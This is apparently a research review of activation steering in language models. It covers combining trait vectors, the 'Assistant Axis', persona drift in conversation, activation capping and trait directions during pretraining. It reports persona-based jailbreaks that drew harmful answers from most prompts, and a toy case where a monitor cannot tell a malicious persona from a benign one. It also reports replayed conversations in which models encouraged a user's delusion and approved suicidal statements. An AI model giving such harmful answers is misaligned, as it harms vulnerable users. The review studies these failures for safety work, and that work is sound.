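Steering a model towards two traits at once usually weakens at least one of them. In the largest study of such pairs, this happened in 107 of 171 cases. Traits the model already showed by default held up better, partly because of how the study defined its labels. Other ways of combining directions weaken the traits less, so two traits that combine poorly under one method may still be compatible.

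### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover four domains: a clinician's manner with patients, general style and temperament, teaching young children, and working as an AI agent on assigned tasks. The general domain includes evil, sycophancy, hallucination and the Big Five.

They steered each trait at several layers with up to 2.5 times its vector, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. They labeled each trait based on its baseline, which is its average score without steering, and its gain, which is how far the score rose at the strongest setting, averaged over the layers.

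| Label | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | At least 70 | At most 10 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | At least 10, with an upward trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | Below 70 | At most 10, or no usable direction |

The two models differed mainly in the general domain:

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
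| Clinician | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

There are 18 general traits for gpt-oss-20b because the standard procedure failed to extract a direction for "evil". This failure does not show that the model lacks such a direction.

Hyperbole rose most in both models, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination rose 39 points in Qwen, and sycophancy rose 33 in gpt-oss-20b. Bas and Novak (2025) found something similar in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. Hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy were among the behaviours that steering strengthened most compared with prompting.

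For the clinician traits, Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist who had not seen the steering results which ones were desirable. The psychologist chose seven. Six of them, including empathy, trustworthiness and epistemic humility, were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. The seventh, an exploratory stance, was not natural, and the psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation. The labels therefore matched the psychologist's judgement on 16 of 17 traits. Six traits picked at random would all be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 attempts.

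This is good evidence that the models' default manner resembles what a clinician would want, but it comes from one psychologist, and trait names such as "over-pathologizing" and "excessive validation" make some of the judgements easy. Zeng and colleagues also write that all ten undesirable traits are steerable, which can't be true in both models. Each model has a different intractable clinician trait, so at least one undesirable trait must be intractable in one of them.

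### Why some traits barely respond

Many natural traits may fail to respond to steering because they already score near the top of the scale. Zeng and colleagues also tried to predict the labels from unsteered answers, mostly by checking whether the baseline score reached 70. The predictions were correct for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b, so the labels depend mostly on how the model behaves without steering.

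Subtracting a vector would show whether steering can change a trait that already scores near the maximum, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered in both directions. They studied eight tendencies from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types, such as extraverted intuition, which involves exploring new possibilities. Psychologists dispute the theory, but Zai and colleagues used it only as a list of behaviours to measure.

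In Gemma-3-4B, the questionnaire score for extraverted intuition was 81.4 out of 100 without steering. Steering upward raised it to at most 86.0, but steering downward lowered it to 36.0. This tendency would count as natural by the thresholds above, because its baseline is high and its gain is below 10, yet the model clearly has a direction that changes it. Across three models and all eight tendencies, no score rose more than 10.8 points above its baseline.

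A trait can also respond to steering and still count as intractable, because the cutoff is an average gain of at most 10. If a trait rises by 45 points at one of five layers and doesn't change at the others, its average gain is only 9. Large negative gains also fall below the cutoff. Zeng and colleagues list humour among the most natural traits in gpt-oss-20b, although steering towards it lowered the humour score by 27 points.

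Some behaviours may resist steering because they require knowledge. Bas and Novak found that steering Llama towards public figures such as Marie Curie gave an average score of 51, compared with 89 when they prompted the model to play them. For personality traits, steering scored 91 and prompting 88. They suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but is less effective at supplying the facts and vocabulary needed for an impersonation.

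### Scoring 171 pairs

Zeng and colleagues then tested every pair of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20, each at the maximum strength of 2.5, and compared each trait's score with its highest score when steered alone.

A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither has dropped by more than 20 points. It is dominant if one trait scores at least 50 while the other has dropped by more than 20. It is destructive if both have dropped by more than 20.

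Suppose that sarcasm reaches 85 when steered alone and optimism reaches 75. Three possible results of steering them together would receive these labels:

| Sarcasm in the pair | Optimism in the pair | Drops | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 5 and 15 | Constructive |
| 80 | 30 | 5 and 45 | Dominant |
| 40 | 30 | 45 and 45 | Destructive |

The definitions of "dominant" and "destructive" overlap. If sarcasm scored 60 and optimism 30, the pair would be dominant because sarcasm is above 50, but also destructive because both traits have dropped by more than 20. The number of pairs under each label therefore depends on how one classifies such cases.

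| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All 40 collapses occurred between two steerable traits, such as evil with sarcasm, anger or sycophancy. In mixed pairs, at worst, the steerable trait gave way. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors that keep the model's behaviour from collapsing.

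### Do default traits act as anchors?

The labels would produce much of this pattern even without anchoring. Suppose a natural trait scores 85 without steering and 90 with its own vector, while a steerable trait scores 10 without steering and 70 with its vector. If the two vectors cancel, the model answers as if it were not steered. The natural trait then drops by 5 points and the steerable one by 60, which makes the pair dominant. Two steerable traits would both drop by 60, making their pair destructive, and two natural traits would be constructive. Only pairs of steerable traits would collapse, because every other pair includes a trait that the model shows without steering.

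The real results go beyond this, since both traits survived in 26 of the 48 mixed pairs. Some steerable vectors probably also push natural traits down, as the side effects among the Big Five suggest, yet no mixed pair collapsed. This is compatible with anchoring, but testing it requires steering the steerable trait alone and scoring the natural one. If the natural trait stays high without its own vector, that vector is not needed as an anchor.

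Another useful control, like the one in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), would replace the natural trait's vector with random vectors of the same length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such controls. Their evidence for anchoring is also narrower than 51 pairs suggest, because the natural trait in every pair is one of the same three.

**Maximum strength.** Using the strongest setting for both vectors may have pushed the model too far. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of *c*, adding each at strength *α* gives a total push equivalent to a single vector at strength

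$$\alpha\sqrt{2+2c}$$

The destructive pairs had an average similarity of 0.24, so their combined push was equivalent to a strength of about 3.9, well above the maximum of 2.5 in the single-trait tests. Bas and Novak found that trait scores usually rise with moderate steering and then fall as it gets stronger. Two compatible traits could therefore collapse because the combined push is too large.

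Excessive strength alone can't explain the labels. The average similarity was 0.13 for constructive pairs and −0.02 for dominant ones, which gives equivalent strengths of about 3.8 and 3.5. Both strengths are too close to 3.9 to account for such different outcomes.

**Unequal vector lengths.** At the same multiplier, a longer vector shifts the model's activations further. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest trait vector in Llama-3.2-3B was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest, depending on the layer. Some of the 67 dominant pairs may therefore reflect vector length more than any relation between the traits.

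Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge all the answers, including its own. This could bias the comparison between the two models but not the results for pairs, which all came from Qwen. A more relevant problem for the pairs is that they compared this judge with GPT-4.1-mini only on evil, hallucination and sycophancy, all of which are steerable in Qwen. If the judge gave almost any answer a high score for conscientiousness, that trait would look natural and unaffected by interference.

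### Tuning the strengths and changing the method

Weaker steering does not solve the problem. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as sarcasm and a formal tone. They tuned each vector's layer and strength to keep the steered text coherent, then combined the vectors in pairs. Every method they tried lowered the average trait score by at least 15 points, and one trait often dominated.

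They also found a trade-off between trait scores and coherence. In Qwen2.5-7B, applying the two vectors at different layers lowered the trait scores by 27 points on average and left coherence at only 41 out of 100. Scaling both vectors to the same length and adding their average at layer 16 kept coherence at 97 but lowered trait scores by 40 points. Averaging two vectors halves the push from each, so some loss is unavoidable unless one raises the overall strength.

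Ghasemi and colleagues worked with traits closer to character: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. They compared adding vectors with a method that rotates activations. It finds the small space that the selected traits' directions span and turns the part of each activation in that space towards the target traits, without changing its length. It does this only for tokens that point away from a target trait, and can add a small extra push afterwards. For both methods, they chose the strength of the added push to preserve coherence. The table gives the average rise in trait scores on a scale from 0 to 10:

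| Model | Addition, one trait | Addition, two traits | Rotation, one trait | Rotation, two traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.26 | 0.74 | 2.56 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.60 | 0.03 | 2.19 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.51 | 1.67 |

In Qwen, adding two vectors had almost no effect, while rotation kept most of the gain from steering one trait. The model could therefore combine the traits, even though adding their vectors failed to produce the combination. The difference in geometry may not fully explain the improvement, because rotation also acts at every layer, while addition acts at only a few.

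Steering one trait also tends to change another more when their directions are similar. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, measured how much the score for one trait varied as they changed the strength of another. In Llama 2 7B, the variation averaged 1.51 for pairs with similarities between 0.62 and 0.87, and 0.69 for pairs with similarities of 0.30 or less. They reduced the average for the more similar pairs to 0.83 by giving each trait its own coordinate and setting that coordinate to a chosen value instead of shifting it by a fixed amount.

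Their results for warmth and sycophancy show how much interference can remain. Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector raised it only to 30%, and their own method raised it to 42% or 43%. They suggest that some of their training examples express both traits, and they had few examples that were warm without being sycophantic.

### Sequential Adaptive Steering

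When researchers extract two directions separately, they compute each from unsteered activations. Once the first vector has changed the activations, the second may no longer fit them. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, address this with Sequential Adaptive Steering. They find the first trait's direction by training a logistic regression to separate texts high and low in the trait. For the next trait, they train on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered along the first direction by random amounts. For each later trait, they account for all the previous ones in the same way.

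The random steering makes the regression give little weight to the earlier direction. The formula for linear regression given earlier, *w* = *Σ*⁻¹*c*, shows roughly why. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, each with variance 1, and the first trait's direction is (1, 0). If the second trait has *c* = (0.6, 0.8), its regression direction is also (0.6, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.6 with the first. If random steering then raises the variance of the first number to 10, the second trait's direction becomes (0.06, 0.8), and the similarity falls to 0.07.

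Hoppe and colleagues steer different traits at different layers, and they fit the next direction after the first push has passed through the layers in between. Unlike making finished vectors orthogonal, this accounts for how those layers transform the push. It does not account for what happens in the layers after the final intervention.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a demanding combination of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model described itself in response to 44 questionnaire statements, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. They also checked quality using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text.

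| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained directions | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The sequential method moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text. The result also counts against the idea that personality varies along a single axis from bad to good, because moving along that axis could not raise extraversion and neuroticism together. The steered answers did not always make sense. For example, the model called itself "a total diva" in response to a statement about having few artistic interests.

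Before the sequential training, Hoppe and colleagues' regression directions for extraversion and openness were strongly correlated. Frising and Balcells had also used regression and found nearly orthogonal directions, but they had at most 41 data points per trait. Hoppe and colleagues used about 10,000 texts per trait, so their result strengthens the suspicion that the near-orthogonality came partly from too little data.

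### Extracting a joint direction

Zai and colleagues extracted a single direction for two traits together instead of combining two vectors. They had a language model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, then had each model they studied play the characters and answer a questionnaire about the eight Jungian tendencies. They computed the direction for one tendency as the average activation for the ten highest-scoring characters minus the average for the ten lowest-scoring ones. For two tendencies, they did the same after ranking the characters by the sum of both scores.

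They then asked how much of each joint direction the two single directions could explain. They found the weights that gave the best fit,

$$u_{12} \approx w_1u_1 + w_2u_2$$

and measured the length of what was left over. Since they scaled each joint direction to length 1, this residual is 0 for a perfect fit and close to 1 for a random vector.

| Model | Residual with the matching single directions | Residual with unrelated ones |
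|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.19 | 0.38 |

These are averages over 12 combinations. A residual of 0.38 means the single directions account for 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, of the joint direction's squared length. Zai and colleagues conclude that single directions capture part of a joint target but miss some of its structure.

However, the residual may be partly noise. If activations change linearly with the questionnaire scores, the direction extracted by ranking characters on the sum of two scores should be a weighted sum of the two single-trait directions, apart from sampling error. That error could be large, because each average comes from only ten characters and different rankings select different characters. Extracting the same single-trait direction from several sets of characters would show how much residual to expect from sampling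 alone.

Gemma's smaller residuals are not clear evidence that its traits combine better either. Its unrelated directions also fit well, and in half of the combinations one of the two weights was 0.15 or less. For introverted feeling and extraverted thinking, the weights were 0.02 and 1.02, so the joint direction was almost the same as the extraverted thinking direction.

Zai and colleagues tested joint steering on one pair of traits, introverted thinking and extraverted intuition, in Llama-3.1-8B. A single vector changed both scores. They did not test whether the weighted sum of the two traits' separate directions would have had the same effect.

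## Moving a model along the Assistant Axis, and drift in conversation

Steering a model along the Assistant Axis changes the identity it adopts and how often it gives harmful answers. A model also moves along the axis during ordinary conversation, mostly in response to the user's latest message. But characters at the same point on the axis can behave very differently, so a model's position does not determine its moral character.

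### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues steered their three models by adding a multiple of the axis at every token in a middle layer. To test whether this changed the models' identity, they used the 50 assistant-like roles mentioned earlier, such as lawyer and debugger. With four system prompts per role and five questions such as "Who are you?", they collected 1,000 answers at each steering strength. A judge model classified the speaker in each answer as the assistant, a human, a nonhuman with an invented name such as "Echo", or a mystical voice.

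All three models dropped the assistant's identity more often when steered away from it, but they replaced it with different characters:

| Model | Usual replacement | At extreme strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and nonhuman about equally often | Mystical, poetic prose |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman | Mystical, poetic prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human | Often still a human with an invented past |

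Llama was the most likely to change identity. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba, but when steered, it said it was born in São Paulo.

The mystical style may come from how the axis is built. Subtracting the axis pushes activations towards the average of the fully played roles, and the list of roles includes ghosts, bards and prophets. Anthropic suggests that the style could be a shared feature of role-playing at its extreme. If so, a list with more everyday occupations and fewer supernatural characters might produce a different style.

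The same kind of push away from the assistant turned Gemma into an invented machine and Qwen into an invented person. Moving away from the assistant therefore does not determine which character a model becomes, which suggests that character has more than one axis.

Part of the effect may come from immersion, or how fully a model plays a character. Danilov and colleagues built a similar axis for the much smaller Gemma-3-4B and steered the features they associate with Immersive Simulation Mode. Strengthening these features moved later activations towards the role-played personas, and suppressing them moved activations towards the assistant. Steering a feature that already points along the axis would trivially cause some of this movement, so the team used random features to estimate that part and subtracted it. According to *The Assistant in Disguise*, an essay on the same research, the remaining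 difference between strengthening and suppressing a feature peaked at 1 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random features' effect, depending on the feature. Some of these effects are modest, but they all go in the expected direction.

### Steering toward the assistant

Some attacks get a language model to adopt a persona that is willing to help with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 such prompts covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a persona. The judge's labels matched a human rater's on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers.

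Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still discussed the topic but gave a harmless answer. Steering away raised the harmful rate slightly, though it was already high. Strong steering damaged the text.

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the test with Qwen3-32B and a different set of requests in nine languages. They rebuilt the axis from only 30 roles and 50 questions, yet their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of harmful requests. Their strongest push toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and a push in the other direction raised it to 57.7%.

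This is good evidence that the Assistant Axis affects safety in this model and that the effect does not depend on one set of prompts. Lu and colleagues got about equally good results when they steered with the first principal component instead, although the two directions are only partly aligned. The evidence therefore does not show that the two directions have different roles.

### Simulated conversations

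A model can move along the axis without anyone attacking it. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like support, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain, they described five users and had a language model, Kimi K2, suggest 20 topics per user, which gave 100 topics per domain. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user with each of the three models under test, for about 3,600 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test had no system prompt, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

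At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the model's answers and projected the average onto the axis. The models moved slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's usual range, while in therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved much further away. The pattern held for every combination of model and simulated user, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model playing the user. All three models that played users could still differ from real people in the same way, for example by escalating more readily.

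To find out which messages moved the model along the axis, the team converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and grouped similar ones. Technical questions and requests for bounded tasks, editing, or practical advice kept the model near the assistant. Messages that asked it to reflect on its own workings, describe what its experience was like, or write in a particular author's voice moved it away. So did emotional disclosures, such as one simulated user's description of how their hands had shaken in a pottery class.

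### What "drift" means

In a regression by Lu and colleagues, the embedding of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis in its next answer, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. This suggests that the model's position depends largely on the latest message, rather than building up turn by turn as the word "drift" implies.

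The two results may seem to conflict, but they are what one would expect if the model simply followed the user. Suppose that the position after message *t* is

$$p_t = f(m_t) + e_t$$

where *f(m)* is the effect of a message and *e* is noise that is independent from turn to turn. The model carries nothing over from earlier turns. The change since the last answer is then

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1}) + e_t - e_{t-1}$$

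If *f* has a variance of 0.6 and the noise has a variance of 0.4, the latest message explains 60% of the variance in position. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the change in position has a variance of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4. The previous message probably had a similar effect to the latest one, so on average only half of the latest message's effect appears as a change. The latest message therefore explains 0.5² × 0.6 = 0.15 of the variance in the change, or about 11%.

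In the regression, the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, but predicted the change from its previous position poorly. The opposite would be expected if each message pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it already was. This suggests that much of the drift comes from changes in the user's messages. A user whose messages become more desperate will move the model further each time, even if the model has no tendency to keep drifting on its own. The simulated users also responded to the model, so the two could still lead each other away from ordinary assistance.

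The regression does not entirely rule out momentum. It pooled messages from all four domains, and a message usually reveals its domain. Some of the 53% to 77% may therefore reflect overall differences between domains, such as coding and therapy, more than the exact message.

One of the case studies suggests that a model's behavior depends on both the latest message and the earlier conversation. Lu and colleagues began a conversation with Qwen by giving it a harmful persona, which moved it far from the assistant, and it complied with several unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back into the assistant's range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, but in the other half the earlier conversation apparently still had some influence.

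Models may also differ in how quickly they move. In a pilot experiment described in *The Assistant in Disguise*, another model played an emotional user in ten-turn conversations, starting from 12 prompts. The immersion features became active in Gemma's first answer and stayed at about 72% of their role-play level. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were inactive in the first answer and reached role-play levels by the fourth. One conversation began with a user who felt helpless about tiling a kitchen. By the tenth turn, Llama was describing itself holding the user close. Llama's change looks like gradual drift, but the user's messages were also changing and may explain part of it.

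### The same question after different histories

Asking a model the same question after different conversations separates the effect of history from that of the latest message. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho* with 57 real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a personal question, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was, and the drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

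The main comparison used one long session and 23 models from ten companies. In 17 of the models, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30. Typically, the answer changed from denying any preference to naming Python. There was almost no gap on factual questions, such as the capital of France. The conversation history therefore affects later answers to the same question.

However, in the corpus of 57 sessions, the change was already present at the earliest checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards rather than building up. An unrelated coding session had nearly the same effect as the real one, and so did the real one with its contents shuffled. A long stretch of agentic coding seems to change how a model speaks more or less at once. This also qualifies the finding that coding keeps a model from drifting. Lu and colleagues measured models as they answered coding questions, whereas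 Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask about something personal.

The original study of the axis used only open models of moderate size, none of them trained for reasoning except Qwen, whose reasoning mode was off. The coding study includes several newer and stronger models, with very different results:

| Model | Drift gap (0–3 scale) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.47 |
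| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 | 0.01 |

The gap for GPT-6 can't be distinguished from zero, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.06. The smaller gaps also depend on the choice of judge. For Sonnet 5, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, so even its direction is uncertain. The behaviour itself isn't harmful. A model that names a favourite language has become less formal, which its developer might not mind.

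Activations are not available for most of these models, but Ding and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis in Qwen3-32B. They measured how far a coding session had moved the model along the original axis, then steered it back by up to one and a half times that distance. The projection recovered as intended, but the answers did not become more assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24.

This small experiment tested only four steering strengths at one layer and did not check fluency, so damaged text might explain the lower score. In the same model, steering toward the assistant made harmful answers rarer but did not restore the model's usual reticence about preferences. If both results hold up, being "assistant-like" consists of at least two things that steering along the axis does not change together.

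### Angels, demons and harmful answers

Moving away from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely, but not inevitable. Lu and colleagues had each model play one of 275 roles and answer one of ten harmless questions. They measured the model's position on the axis in this first answer, then followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between distance from the assistant and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52.

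A linear relation of this strength accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while those far from it gave anything from few to many. A model's position is therefore much more informative about its safety when it is near the assistant end.

The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers much more often. Position on the axis therefore does not determine moral character. The two roles must differ in at least one other property of the model's state that the axis does not measure.

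For example, in a toy model whose activations have three numbers, let the Assistant Axis be *v* = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1, and let the third number represent malice. The demon's activation is (1, 2, 3) and the angel's is (1, 2, −3). Both have a projection of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 on the axis, because they differ only in the third number, which has zero weight on the axis. A monitor that reported only the projection would give the same result for both characters.

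The correlation does not establish cause and effect, because the role's description stays in the system prompt and tells the demon to be wicked. Its answers might follow from that instruction rather than from the persona's position in activation space. But this possibility does not show that a single axis is enough to describe the persona, because whatever the model takes from the instruction must still be somewhere in its activations when it answers.

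A model can also be immersed in role-play without becoming harmful. *The Assistant in Disguise* reports three conversations in which Llama's features indicated immersion, but it still repeated its safety refusals.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, argue that one axis can broadly indicate whether a model tends towards good or bad behaviour, but gives users too little information to judge that behaviour. They instead showed people a chatbot's projections on six trait directions, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and updated the display at every turn. In a trial with 246 participants, those who saw the changing display anticipated and evaluated the chatbot's behaviour better than those who saw a fixed one. The participants were real users, unlike those in the simulated conversations, but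 the trial did not compare six traits with one axis or test whether real users cause the same movement along the axis.

### Activation capping

Steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold *τ*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

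Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. If the projection is above *τ*, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below *τ*, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to *τ*.

In the toy example, the demon's projection is 2. With a threshold of 4, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* = (1.6, 1.2, 0). The activation becomes (2.6, 3.2, 3), whose projection is 4. An ordinary assistant activation of (5, 1, 0) has a projection of 4.6, which is above the threshold, so it doesn't change. Plain steering by 2*v* would have raised that projection too, to 6.6.

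The name is slightly misleading, since the method sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" for a maximum. It applies both floors and caps to a model's written reasoning, using directions related to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 answers per model onto the axis and compared four percentiles as candidates. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped several consecutive layers, 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They do not report a best setting for Gemma.

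With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60%. (Anthropic puts it at roughly 50% in its summary.) Four benchmarks showed no overall loss of ability:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

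The attacks originally drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, far more than without an attack. The reduction might also be smaller on new attacks, because the researchers chose this setting from many, partly for how well it worked on attacks of this kind.

The toy model suggests one reason capping does not eliminate harm. Capping moves the demon to (2.6, 3.2, 3) and the angel to (2.6, 3.2, −3). Both are closer to the assistant, but the demon is as malicious as before. Capping can still help if later layers respond to the assistant-like part of the activation by declining or redirecting the request, or if the real axis, unlike the toy one, overlaps with malice.

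The team also replayed several troubling conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, it hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had failed to recognise that a distressed user was expressing suicidal thoughts and responded with approval. With capping, it recognised the distress. The replays reused the original user messages, so they do not show how a user would have reacted to the better answers.

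### What capping might cost

The four benchmarks cover little of what people use role-play for. Requests for a distinctive authorial voice move a model away from the assistant, so a cap may well make its fiction blander, and it would restrain the model when it plays an angel as well as a demon. *The Assistant in Disguise* gives a small example of a related intervention, suppressing an immersion feature in Gemma. A user had jokingly asked the model to settle an office dispute as a "wise digital oracle", and it played along. With the feature suppressed, it made a plain offer of help instead, which the essay describes as less appealing.

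Capping may also alter ordinary answers more often than one would expect. Lu and colleagues note that their threshold is close to the default assistant's average projection. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, nearly half of them fall below the threshold, and capping changes them. Judging by the benchmark scores, these changes do little damage, at least in English.

Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's default state in 31 languages with the English threshold, using the layers that the original study had capped. The default state was above the threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model's usual behaviour even without drift, and the change would tend to be largest in languages with the least text on the web. They suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language.

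## What is present before a model is trained as an assistant

Most of the experiments described so far used finished assistants, so the directions they found could be products of assistant training. Studies of earlier stages suggest that trait directions form long before assistant training begins. Later training changes how strongly some directions affect behaviour more than others, which is evidence for several traits rather than a single axis.

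### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books and code. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but it has not learned to act as an assistant and may continue a question with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. OLMo-3-7B went through these three stages in order. Its reinforcement learning used rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether the answer to a maths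 problem is correct.

### Four traits in 17 checkpoints

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. The first was saved after 4.2 billion tokens and the last after 6.1 trillion.

Base models have not learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers gave the model text to continue. For evil, one version described a man called Alex who wants to cause suffering, and the opposite version described an Alex with a strong ethical compass. Each then introduced a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet. The researchers filtered the continuations and took the difference between the average activations for the two versions, as usual. They tested the resulting vectors on 20 other situations, with no description of Alex's character.

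The earliest usable vectors came after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. By 21 billion tokens, the effect of steering with them was easy to see. When the text included a question about how Alex would deal with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, but with the evil vector added it wrote that he would have to kill them.

At the earliest checkpoints, the model's text was incoherent or did not show the trait, so there was nothing to average. The model may already have represented the traits by then, in a form this method can't detect. Once extraction was possible, how often a checkpoint expressed a trait on request did not seem to determine how strongly its vector steered. Some vectors from checkpoints that rarely succeeded steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints.

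### How much of the early direction survives

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones from pretraining. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints were much more similar, so the directions turned gradually. If the similarity were 0.92 at each of the 14 steps from the checkpoint at 13 billion tokens to the last one, and each turn were in a new direction, the first and last vectors would have a similarity of 0.92¹⁴, or about 0.31. The real steps were unequal, with the largest turns early in training.

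Even so, the early vectors steered the finished assistant, though later ones generally worked better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the same direction persists through every stage of training. This is a strong claim, because the early and final vectors are 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The early vector steered the finished model towards evil when added at 0.55 times the length of a typical activation. About 0.17 of a typical activation's length would then lie along the final direction, which might be enough to produce the trait. The rest could also contribute, because later layers can turn different directions into similar behaviour. The result shows that the finished model still responds to something in the early vector, but the direction itself may have changed considerably.

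The content of the model's "evil" text also changed. The researchers had a judge model label the text using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for wounded pride, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout, perhaps because of the prompts, but harm for pleasure became more common early in pretraining. The sycophantic text came to include fewer answers that avoided addressing a problematic view directly.

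### Traits change at different times

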